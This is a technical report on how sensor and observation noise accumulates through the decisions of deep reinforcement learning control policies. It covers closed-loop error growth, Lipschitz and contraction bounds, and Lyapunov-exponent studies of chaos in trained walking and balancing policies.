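# How observation noise accumulates over the decisions of deep reinforcement learning policies

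## Policies, observations and noise

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to make a long series of decisions. The trained network, called a policy, receives readings from sensors or a screen, outputs an action, then receives new readings and acts again. Researchers have built such policies for video games, walking robots, robot hands and energy systems.

The readings are seldom exact. Joint sensors jitter, cameras sit slightly crooked and signals arrive late. A wrong reading can cause a wrong action, which moves the robot to a position it would not otherwise have reached, and the next decision starts from there. Over hundreds of decisions the errors may die out, stay about the same size, or grow until the robot falls.

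### The decision process

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) and a reward function R(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

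One example is Duke Humanoid V2, a walking robot described in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It is 1.2 m tall, weighs 36 kg and has 31 powered joints in its body and camera mounts. Its true state includes the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt and velocity of the trunk, and the contact between feet and floor. Fifty times a second, the policy outputs an action, which is 31 numbers that shift the joints' target positions. The laws of mechanics determine the transition to the next state. The reward rises when the robot follows the commanded speed and keeps its balance, and falls when its feet slip, it moves jerkily or it wastes energy.

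Training searches for a policy with a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task). Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, this is equivalent to assuming that the task ends at each step with probability 1−γ, which gives an expected lifetime of about 1/(1−γ) steps, called the horizon. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds, and a fall 100 steps away counts 37% as much as a fall now.

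"Horizon" can also mean the number of steps a task runs, which may be much smaller in training than in use. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained a humanoid to dance using ten-second episodes of 500 decisions. The full routine lasts 43 seconds and takes 2,148 consecutive decisions, which Shehata notes gives small errors time to accumulate into falls.

### How the policies learn

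DQN (deep Q-network) suits tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as the buttons of a game controller. Its network estimates the return from each action, and training moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. When two actions have nearly equal estimates, a tiny change in the observation can switch the choice.

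PPO (proximal policy optimization) and SAC (soft actor-critic) can handle continuous actions such as joint targets. PPO runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, and limits how far the policy may change in one update. Shehata trained the dancing robot with PPO, on 2,048 simulated copies at once. SAC trains a second network, the critic, to estimate returns, and adjusts the policy toward actions with high estimates, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. It can also reuse old experience, which PPO mostly discards. Duke Humanoid V2 uses a policy trained with a variant of SAC.

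Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed summary of the situation will change after an action and what reward will follow. It trains the policy on those predictions instead of in the environment. *Learning to Crawl* (2025) takes a similar approach with a soft crawling robot, fitting a world model to sensor data and then training the policy on that model.

In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task and the network learns to reproduce the expert's actions, without needing a reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two main ways to train such controllers. This report includes imitation learning because much of the theory of accumulating errors comes from studying it.

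### What counts as observation noise

An observation is what the policy receives about the true state at one step. Observation noise is any difference between the observation and the true state that does not change the state itself. For example, if a knee sensor reads 0.51 radians when the knee is at 0.50, the knee's next movement still starts from 0.50. The error can do harm only by changing the policy's action, so a policy that ignored the knee sensor would be unaffected by its errors.

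Action noise enters one stage later than observation noise, when the motors make a different movement from the one the policy chose. With changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor or a heavier load, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) writes the observation as a probability p(o | s) and the dynamics as p(s′ | s, a). It counts action noise as part of the dynamics, because a stands for the action before the noise. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives action noise its own category. Its formula for observation noise also computes the reward from the noisy state, whereas *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for disturbed tasks, computes the return from the true state. Using the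 true state fits the robot better, because a wrong reading does not change whether it has fallen.

Wibowo and colleagues compare observation noise with action noise, using results from that benchmark for a PPO policy on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy, trained without noise, earned a return of 5,751 in clean conditions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut this to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations are not necessarily equally strong disturbances. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports the opposite order for steering by 64 laser distance readings, where noise on the actions did more damage than noise on the sensors at matched levels. That experiment included the noise in both training and testing, so the two results do not contradict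 each other, but neither supports a general ranking.

### Forms of noise

The forms of observation noise differ mainly in how the error at one step relates to the error at the next.

Independent random error takes a new value with each observation. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) lists the sizes of error used in training legged robots: up to 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) on joint angles, up to 1.5 radians per second on joint speeds, and up to 5 cm on the robot's map of the ground.

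When observation error varies slowly, neighbouring readings have mostly the same error. Shehata points out that position estimates on real legged robots drift in this way and also have offsets. A policy trained to handle only jitter moves sideways as it follows the wrong estimate, and may fall.

A persistent offset stays the same throughout an episode. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) names two ordinary causes: misaligned coordinate frames between simulation and reality, and errors in the camera's parameters. Averaging does not remove an offset. The simulated motion sensor in *Learning to Crawl* has an offset of 0.05 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the measured quantity held still, averaging 16 readings would reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.05, equal to the offset. Averaging 400 would reduce it to 0.01 but leave the offset at 0.05.

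Readings also go missing or arrive late. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* deletes 15% of the depth camera's points during training. A late reading was correct when it was taken, so its error is how far the robot has moved since. If a joint turns at 5 radians per second and its reading arrives one fiftieth of a second late, the reading is off by 0.1 radians, ten times the random error on joint angles given above.

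Worst-case noise consists of errors that a real or imagined opponent chooses, within a size limit, to lower the return as far as possible. It sets a limit on the harm that any noise of that size can do, including noise from ordinary sensors, which do not behave like opponents. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts research on robustness by what is disturbed and whether an opponent causes the disturbance. The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is the decision problem in which such an opponent alters only what the policy sees.

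### Why noise changes the best policy

When observations only partly reveal the state, the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling and colleagues add to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′. This model covers random sensor error, and it also covers a persistent offset if the hidden state includes the unknown offset. It does not cover worst-case noise, because the opponent follows no fixed probabilities.

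A policy that is best with perfect observations need not be best in a POMDP, and Kaelbling and colleagues show why with a small puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other door earns 10. With perfect information, the best policy is to open the safe door at once. Now suppose that the only information comes from listening, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the safe door 85% of the time. Someone who listens once and then acts as though the answer were certain can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points from opening the door, not counting the point lost by listening.

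The best policy for a long run of such choices is to listen until one side leads by two. At that point the chance of being right is about 97%, and the expected payoff from opening is about +6.7. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best policy is to wait for a lead of five.

Noise has changed the best behaviour in two ways. The agent now needs memory, because the latest sound alone is not enough, and listening is now worthwhile, whereas it would waste points with perfect information. Walking robots face the same problem in a milder form. The policy of Duke Humanoid V2 receives the last 20 sets of readings, or 0.4 seconds of history. A robot unsure of its footing might also do better with a more cautious gait than the one that earns the most reward under perfect sensing.

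### Once round the loop

Suppose the robot is standing still and should hold its knee at 0.50 radians. The true state is 0.50, but the sensor reads 0.51. The policy responds to an error that does not exist and shifts the joint's target down. By the next decision, 20 milliseconds later, the knee has moved to, say, 0.495. With a correct reading it would have stayed at 0.50. This gap of 0.005 is the deviation, the distance between the true state reached with noise and the one the robot would have reached without it. At that decision, even a perfect sensor would read 0.495, so the policy now has a real error to correct, usually along with a new reading error.

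This arrangement, in which the policy's actions produce the states it sees next, is a closed loop. In an open-loop test, the tester instead feeds recorded states to the policy, with or without noise, and compares its actions with the right ones. The actions are not carried out, so a mistake on one recorded state has no effect on the next. Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) starts from a common complaint among practitioners that policies which take their own previous actions as input do well on held-out recordings but perform far worse in use.

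Roboticists also use the term "open-loop execution" for a different practice, in which the robot carries out several planned actions before it consults the policy again. The robot's errors have their full consequences in this practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines it.

### What "compounding" can mean

Writers on this subject often say that errors compound, but they do not all mean the same thing.

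Sometimes accumulation means only that many independent mistakes add up. If a policy makes a serious mistake once in a thousand decisions, it will make about two in the 2,148 decisions of the dance routine, with a 12% chance of making none. This requires no feedback. The expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and an open-loop test can measure the mistake rate.

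A second meaning of compounding is that a deviation, even from a single mistake, carries over from step to step and changes size. If the closed loop multiplies a deviation by 1.05 at each step, an initial 0.01 grows to about 1.3 after 100 steps. If the factor is 0.95, it shrinks to less than 0.0001. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) uses compounding in this sense, and its proof relies on an entry greater than one in magnitude in the matrix that approximates the closed loop. An open-loop test cannot detect such growth, because deviations in it never carry over to the next step.

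In imitation learning, "compounding" usually refers to errors that lead the policy into unfamiliar states. The policy has trained on states the expert reached. A small error takes the robot slightly outside them, where the policy is less reliable, and further errors take it further out. *Stable-BC* (2024) combines this meaning with the previous one: it tracks the distance between the robot's current state and the states in the training data, and calls the errors compounding when that distance grows. A standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reached with the right actions, and adds them to the training data.

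Reinforcement learning gives a policy some protection against unfamiliar states, because the policy trains on the states its own actions lead to. This protection weakens when noise appears only after training, as it did in the HalfCheetah test. The drop in return from 5,751 to 901 could have come from frequent bad actions, growing deviations, unfamiliar states or some mixture of these, and the return alone is not enough to distinguish them.

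## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong state

The knee example showed the effect of a single error over one decision. The effect over hundreds of decisions is easiest to see in a system small enough to solve exactly.

### One number to control

Take a balancing robot whose true state is one number, x, its lean from upright in degrees. Left alone, the lean grows by 10% per step. The policy adds a correction u:

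x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t)

The policy receives the lean plus a reading error ε(t), and pushes back in proportion to what it receives:

u(t) = −k·(x(t) + ε(t))

The number k is the strength of the response. Putting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (1.1 − k)·x(t) − k·ε(t). Without noise, the robot would follow the same equation with ε = 0. Subtracting one from the other leaves an equation for the deviation d:

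d(t+1) = c·d(t) − k·ε(t), where c = 1.1 − k

The strength k appears in both terms, so it determines how much of an existing deviation survives to the next step and how much of each new reading error enters the true state.

Suppose the robot is upright and a single reading is wrong by one degree, with perfect readings afterwards. At k = 0.3, the robot moves to −0.3 degrees, and each later step multiplies that lean by 0.8, so only 0.04 degrees remain ten steps after the bad reading. At k = 0.05, the robot moves only to −0.05 degrees, but each later step multiplies the lean by c = 1.05, so it reaches 6.3 degrees 100 steps after the bad reading.

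Real sensors make a new error at every step. Let the errors be independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let V be the variance of the deviation. A new error has no correlation with the deviation already present, so their variances add:

V(t+1) = c²·V(t) + k²σ²

If c lies between −1 and 1, V settles at k²σ²/(1 − c²), where the two sides are equal. If c is exactly 1, V grows by k²σ² at every step, so the standard deviation after T steps is kσ√T. If c is below −1 or above 1, the deviation grows exponentially.

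| Response k | Factor c | Standard deviation after 100 steps | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 20.5σ | grows 5% per step |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.0σ | grows as 0.1σ√T |
| 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.46σ | steady (the minimum) |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.50σ | steady |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1σ | steady |
| 2.0 | −0.90 | 4.6σ | steady |
| 2.2 | −1.10 | about 66,000σ | grows 10% per step |

### Weak and strong responses

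The policy's response has to be strong enough to correct deviations without injecting too much noise. At k = 2.0 the loop is stable, but the policy overcorrects so much that the robot swings from side to side, and the deviation is ten times that at the best setting. Above k = 2.1 the swings grow.

Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the best k, at which c = 1/1.1 and the standard deviation is σ√(1.1² − 1), or 0.46σ, the minimum for any policy of this proportional form. If the lean doubled at each step instead of growing by 10%, the minimum would be 1.7σ, so the faster a system diverges without control, the more sensor noise must show up in its true state.

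Short tests can be misleading here because the growth in deviation shows only later. The policy with k = 0.05 lets in so little noise that, for the first 24 steps, its typical deviation is smaller than that of the policy with k = 0.3.

The middle case, c = 1, occurs in practice. For example, when a walking robot is trained to follow a commanded speed, its reward doesn't depend on where it is on the floor. Training therefore doesn't teach the policy to correct the robot's position, so the effects of small speed errors accumulate in its position even though it recovers its balance after each one.

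The choice of k should account for starting errors and outside pushes as well as deviation from the noise-free path. With k = 0, reading errors have no effect, but a robot that starts one degree off upright passes 90 degrees within 48 steps. If random pushes with the same standard deviation as the reading errors also act on the robot, the best k rises from 0.19 to about 0.70. In a system that settles by itself, say with 0.9 in place of 1.1, such pushes and starting errors are the only reasons to respond, since observation noise alone would favour k = 0.

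Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, found the same trade-off in a simulated vehicle. They trained two policies to imitate an expert controller that steered the vehicle along a path, and capped how sharply each policy could respond to its reading. The expert's sensitivity was 0.51, so the policy capped at 1 copied it exactly, but the policy capped at 0.1 could not, which made it follow the path poorly when readings were perfect. With reading errors of up to 0.5, the expert and its exact copy got worse, while the policy capped at 0.1 performed about as it had before.

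Learned policies tend to react disproportionately to small changes in the state. Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class*, attribute the jittery actions of many learned controllers to this excessive sensitivity. When they trained a policy by ordinary imitation on 20 successful runs through a maze, its torques oscillated and it took a poor route. Training it to also match the rate of change of the expert's actions gave smoother torques and a better route. The maze demonstration concerned sensitivity rather than sensor noise, but such sensitivity would add error through the k·ε term.

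### Many dimensions

A robot with dozens of joints needs matrices in place of the numbers 1.1 and k. Write the next state as f(s, a) and the policy's action as π(s). A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives, which records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian of the closed loop is

A = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)·(∂π/∂s)

The first part is the environment's own effect on a deviation, and the second is what the policy's reaction adds. In the balancing example, the first part is 1.1, the second is −k, and A is c.

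A reading error ε at step 0 shifts the action by (∂π/∂s)·ε, and so shifts the next state by (∂f/∂a)·(∂π/∂s)·ε. Call this first shift d(1). From then on each step multiplies the deviation by that step's Jacobian:

d(t) ≈ A(t−1) · … · A(2) · A(1) · d(1)

If a new error occurs at every step, the total deviation is approximately the sum of such products, one for each error, as long as deviations are small. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, discussed in the next section, is the average exponential growth rate of such a product.

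With matrices, checking each step separately does not show whether deviations will shrink over a sequence of steps. One example is the pair A₁, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and A₂, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Repeating either one alone eventually shrinks any deviation toward zero. Alternating them multiplies some deviations by about 4.5 every two steps, because each matrix amplifies the component that the other has just enlarged. A gait that alternates between left and right support could in principle behave this way, even if each phase looks safe by itself.

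Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, used the continuous-time version of A to test neural controllers near their resting point. The task was to calm an unstable fluid-like system with 64 state variables and two controls. They trained networks to reproduce optimal actions, measured their accuracy on 66,060 recorded points, then ran each in closed loop from 100 starting states. Stability improved with accuracy on average, but some very accurate networks still failed. One followed the optimal path closely for about 15 time units and then went unstable. A likely reason is that the accuracy test measures error in the policy's actions, while A depends on the slope ∂π/∂s, which can be wrong even when the actions are nearly right. Their two new designs built a standard linear stabilizing controller into the network,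 and every controller of these designs stabilized the system, including those with low accuracy.

### A worst-case bound

Jacobians describe small deviations around one path. Theorists often want a limit that holds everywhere, and for this they use Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Let L be the constant of the dynamics and M that of the policy:

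‖f(s, a) − f(s′, a′)‖ ≤ L·(‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖)

‖π(o) − π(o′)‖ ≤ M·‖o − o′‖

Suppose no reading error exceeds δ. At step t the noisy run is a distance d(t) from the noise-free run, so the policy's observation differs from the noise-free state by at most d(t) + δ. The actions then differ by at most M·(d(t) + δ). Putting this into the inequality for f gives

d(t+1) ≤ L·(d(t) + M·d(t) + M·δ) = L(1+M)·d(t) + L·M·δ

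Starting from d(0) = 0 and writing g = L(1+M), the bound after t steps is

d(t) ≤ L·M·δ·(1 + g + g² + … + gᵗ⁻¹)

For g above 1, this grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar bound for CMR (contractive mapping for robustness), a method for training humanoid robots. They also start from an action difference of at most M·(d(t) + δ), but their next line, L·(d(t) + M·δ), omits the term M·d(t), so the growth factor becomes L instead of L(1+M).

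A simple case shows that the term is necessary. Let the dynamics be s + a and let the policy return its reading as the action, so that L = 1 and M = 1. Starting from zero with a constant reading error δ, the state goes to δ, then 3δ, then 7δ, and reaches 1,023δ after ten steps. The printed recursion gives a bound of only 10δ. The recursion would be correct if the policy did not react to the deviation, as in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), where the real and predicted runs use the same fixed list of actions and the factor is L alone. Omitting the term understates the worst-case effect of noise, so the mistake does not weaken the motive for CMR. The separate bound that Zeng and colleagues prove for contracting representations does not rely on the recursion.

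Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) derived the factor L(1+M) in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, while studying how quickly the expected return can change between neighbouring states. Each further step of lookahead multiplies that sensitivity by γL(1+M), where γ is the discount factor. If this product is below 1, the sensitivity has a finite limit even over an endless task. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) refines the factor by using separate constants for how the dynamics respond to changes in the state and in the action.

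### Why the bound is pessimistic

The condition γL(1+M) < 1 is hard to meet. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, M must be about 0.01 or less, so the policy can hardly react to anything. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, call the condition very demanding and often unrealistic. They point out that an L below 1 would not help much in practice, because it describes an environment where all states draw together whenever the same actions are repeated.

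The bound can be far too large, as in the balancing robot example. The robot has L = 1.1 and, with k = 0.3, M = 0.3, which gives g = 1.43. After 100 steps, the bound on the deviation is about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ times δ, while the true worst case, calculated from the exact equation, is 1.5δ.

The bound overestimates the error because Lipschitz constants measure the size of a reaction but not its direction. If the robot leans one degree too far, the environment turns this into 1.1 degrees and the policy corrects 0.3 of it, so the exact calculation gives 1.1 - 0.3 = 0.8. The bound has to allow for a policy that pushes the wrong way, so it adds the 0.3 instead. Even with separate constants for state and action, the factor only improves to 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4. This factor grows with every increase in k, although raising k from 0.05 to 0.19 is what rescues the robot.

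No general formula in terms of L and M can be sharper, because some systems reach the limit. Maran and colleagues give an example with only one possible action, so the policy cannot counteract deviations. The state is a number between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by 1.15 until it hits an end of the range, and the reward equals the state. With γ = 0.75, the return near zero changes by 7.27 per unit of state, exactly matching the formula. With γ = 0.9, the rate of change at zero is infinite, but the return stays finite because the state cannot leave its range. Deviations in a real robot also stop growing exponentially at some point, at the latest when the robot has fallen over.

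The bound does not apply to some policies. A DQN policy can switch from one button to another when its reading changes by an arbitrarily small amount, so it has no finite M.

### Stable loops keep deviations bounded

Control theory avoids the pessimism by analyzing the closed loop as a whole. A closed loop is contracting if it brings nearby states closer together, so deviations shrink. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a version of this property that also covers action errors. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. An action error of size e causes a deviation of at most C·e at the next step, and this bound is multiplied by ρ at each later step. The effects of several errors add.

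Observation noise fits this directly. A policy that receives s + ε instead of s makes an action error of at most M·δ. Adding up the shrinking effects of all past errors gives

d(t) ≤ C·M·δ·(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) ≤ C·M·δ/(1 − ρ)

The deviation stays within a fixed multiple of the reading error no matter how long the task runs. For the balancing robot with k = 0.3, C is 1 and ρ is 0.8, so the formula gives 1.5δ, which is the true worst-case deviation.

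Al Makdah and colleagues prove a related result for noisy readings that covers all three regimes. It depends on the Lipschitz constant of the expert's closed loop, which already includes the expert's corrections. If the constant is below 1, the deviation levels off. If it equals 1, their upper bound on the deviation grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if it is above 1, the bound grows exponentially unless other stability conditions limit it. At exactly 1, independent errors partly cancel, so the deviation they cause grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Persistent offsets do not cancel, and a later section calculates their effect for the same robot.

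Sontag (2002), in the lecture *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, explains that a linear system that is stable without noise also has this protection, but a nonlinear one may not. A nonlinear system can return to rest from any starting state when there is no error, yet diverge under small control errors. In Sontag's example the state x changes at the rate −x + (x² + 1)·e, where e is the control error. With e = 0, x decays to zero. Starting from x = 1.4, an error that fades from 0.71 to 0.1 over 49 time units drives x up to 10, and x keeps growing as the error keeps fading. Strengthening the controller's response by adding −x to its output prevents this, because it creates a term −x³ that outweighs the error at large x. Bounded errors then have bounded effects. The change raises the controller's Lipschitz constant from 2 to 3, so a designer who looked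 only at M would have rejected it.

The guarantee may also hold only near the intended path. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove that a controller close enough to the optimal one keeps the state within a distance proportional to its largest control error, if that error is below a threshold and the state starts near its target. The guarantee no longer applies if a reading error pushes the state outside that region.

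In imitation learning, a policy trained on a stable expert can itself be unstable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even when both the environment and the expert's closed loop are stable. Zhang and colleagues explain that the learned policy can destabilize the loop, and its action errors then do not stay bounded. For instance, suppose the environment multiplies the state x by 0.9 at each step and adds the action, and the expert always outputs zero. If every demonstration stays within 0.01 of zero, a learned policy that outputs 0.2·x is never wrong by more than 0.002 on the recorded states. But when this policy runs, x is multiplied by 1.1 at each step, so any nonzero x grows exponentially.

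## Chaotic behaviour in trained policies

For the balancing robot, a single number, c, determines whether deviations shrink or grow. No such formula exists for a neural network that controls a simulated walker, but an experimenter can test whether deviations shrink or grow by starting two copies of the simulation from almost the same state, running the same policy in both, and measuring how fast they separate.

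### Lyapunov exponents

The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, is the average exponential rate of this separation. If the copies start a distance |d(0)| apart and are a distance |d(t)| apart after t steps, then

λ₁ = (1/t) · ln(|d(t)| / |d(0)|)

for a vanishingly small starting distance and a very long run. For the balancing robot, λ₁ is ln|c|. This is −0.22 at k = 0.3, where deviations shrink, and +0.05 at k = 0.05, where they grow by 5% per step.

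A system with N state variables has N Lyapunov exponents. As the system runs, a tiny ball of starting states stretches in some directions and shrinks in others until it becomes an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the exponential growth rate of one axis. The longest axis grows as e^(λ₁t), where λ₁ is the largest exponent. The ellipsoid's volume grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the exponents.

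Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify trained policies by the signs of the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, and the sum of the exponents. If λ₁ is negative, the closed loop is stable. If both are positive, it is unstable. If λ₁ is positive and the sum is negative, they call it chaotic. Nearby paths then separate exponentially but stay inside a limited region, the chaotic attractor. This is possible because the dynamics fold the state space as well as stretch it. Once two paths are as far apart as the region allows, knowing where one is gives almost no information about the other.

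The signs of the maximum exponent and the sum of the exponents are a useful guide, but they don't prove how a system behaves. A system that multiplies one coordinate by 1.1 and another by 0.5 at each step has a positive maximum (0.10) and a negative sum (−0.60), yet its first coordinate grows without bound. The logistic map, s → 4s(1−s), is a standard example of chaos and stays between 0 and 1, but its only exponent is ln 2, so the sum is positive and the rule would class it as unstable. In a simulated robot, joint limits, limited motor power and the floor keep most of the state within bounds.

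The exponents have to be estimated while the separation is small, because it stops growing once it is as large as the attractor. Young and Pugeault use a standard method due to Benettin and colleagues. They perturb the state by 10⁻⁴ in as many directions as it has variables, four for a cart with a pole and 18 for a walker. Every ten steps, for 1,000 steps in total, they record how much each perturbation has grown or shrunk and reset it to its original size. The perturbations would otherwise all turn toward the direction of fastest growth, so each reset also makes them perpendicular again (Gram–Schmidt orthonormalization), which keeps the slower-growing and shrinking directions measurable. Each exponent is the average logarithm of the growth in one direction.

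### Exponents of trained policies

Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already measured λ₁ for trained policies on seven simulated arms and pendulums without friction or contact. They used the closed-loop Jacobian to track a small separation between trajectories until the policy reached its goal. The exponent was negative for three simple systems, such as a cart with one pole, and positive for four harder ones, such as a cart with three poles. SAC solved all seven tasks, so a positive exponent did not prevent success. Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023), in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, used similar exponents to analyse vehicles steering through unsteady fluid flows.

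Young and Pugeault were, to their knowledge, the first to use the full set of exponents on trained neural-network policies in continuous control. They used seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. For each task, they trained three policies from different random seeds with each of three algorithms: SAC, Dreamer V3 and TD3, a relative of SAC whose policy has no randomness. They measured the exponents from 20 starting states per policy. The simulations and the policies under test were deterministic, so any separation came from the perturbation alone.

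SAC and TD3 produced stable loops on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, while Dreamer V3 produced weak chaos there, with λ₁ between 0.015 and 0.033. All three algorithms produced chaos on the walker and cheetah tasks. A controller that took no actions had an exponent of about zero on every task.

Young and Pugeault correctly conclude from this baseline that the trained networks directly influence the system's stability. But the baseline doesn't show that walking would be stable without a neural network. A walker with no motor commands collapses, so the zero exponent describes a robot lying on the floor. A fairer baseline would be a conventional controller that walks equally well.

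The rewards partly explain the pattern. The simple tasks reward holding the system in one place, which requires the policy to correct every part of the state. In later work, Young and Pugeault point out that the reward for humanoid walking constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed. However, leaving a variable uncorrected is not enough to produce chaos. The robot's position along the floor is uncorrected, but a shift in it persists without growing, which gives an exponent of zero. A positive exponent requires the policy and the mechanics together to amplify deviations.

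### From exponents to steps

A deviation of initial size δ reaches size 1 after about ln(1/δ)/λ₁ steps. Dreamer V3's average λ₁ for walking was 0.1614 per step, so a deviation grows by 17.5% per step. At that rate, a deviation of 10⁻⁴ reaches size 1 in about 57 steps of a 1,000-step episode, unless growth saturates first. For the cheetah, whose λ₁ was 0.0337, the same growth takes about 273 steps. Size 1 is only a rough threshold because the distance combines metres, radians and speeds.

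The formula also implies that measuring a chaotic robot's starting state ten times more accurately keeps a prediction of its path good for only ln(10)/0.1614, or about 14, more steps.

### Chaos in the reward

Two paths can be far apart and still earn the same reward, so Young and Pugeault computed a separate exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative for all three algorithms on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks. Under Dreamer V3's policies, the states on these tasks were chaotic but stayed within a region where the reward was high.

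On the walker and cheetah tasks the reward exponent was positive. In one example, changing the walker's initial torso angle by at most 0.0005 degrees under a trained SAC policy caused the runs to separate after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably. A positive reward exponent alone would not show a loss in total reward, because two walkers that are out of step receive different rewards at any given moment but may end with equal returns.

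The same sensitivity affects training, since a small change in the network's weights also sends the robot down a different path. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, prove that a small change in the starting state changes the return at most in proportion if λ₁ is below −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Below this threshold, the weight of later rewards shrinks as γᵗ faster than the separation between paths grows as e^(λ₁t). The condition has the same form as γL(1+M) < 1 in the previous section, but uses the average growth factor e^λ₁ instead of the worst-case one.

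Above the threshold, the proof guarantees only that the change in return is at most a constant times the α-th power of the change in state or weights, where α = −ln γ/λ₁. For the walker, λ₁ is 0.1614 and α is about 0.06, so making a perturbation a million times smaller lowers this bound by a factor of only 2.4. The graph of return against weights can be fractal, meaning it stays jagged at any magnification and has no slope for training to follow.

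The return may still be smoother than the limit suggests. Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost gives a smooth landscape whatever the dynamics. In their experiments at γ = 0.99, the landscape was smooth for a pendulum but jagged for a two-link acrobot and a one-legged hopper. These policies had random weights, so the plots show what the landscape may look like at the start of training, not how a trained policy behaves. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) presents similar landscapes for several simulated robots and describes a positive λ₁ as typical of many continuous-control environments.

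### Penalizing divergent futures

Young and Pugeault's first remedy adds a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. Dreamer's world model is partly random, so it can predict several different futures from the same situation. The method generates three futures and measures their variance at each step, in the predicted states and in the model's internal summaries. It adds these variances to the policy's loss, so training favours actions whose predicted outcomes stay close together.

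The penalty is a proxy for λ₁. The variance also reflects randomness in the policy's actions and uncertainty in the world model. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the method may work less well where the world model predicts poorly.

They then tested the policies with independent Gaussian noise on every observation, with standard deviations from 0 to 1. None of the policies had trained with noise. The table gives the returns and exponents measured without noise, and the last column gives the outcome of the noise test. The maximum return is 1,000.

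| Task | Return, Dreamer V3 | Return with penalty | λ₁, Dreamer V3 | λ₁ with penalty | Effect of penalty on return under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | not reported |
| Cart-pole balance | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | better |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | better |
| Walker stand | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | similar |
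| Walker walk | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | better |
| Walker run | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | better |
| Cheetah run | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | similar |

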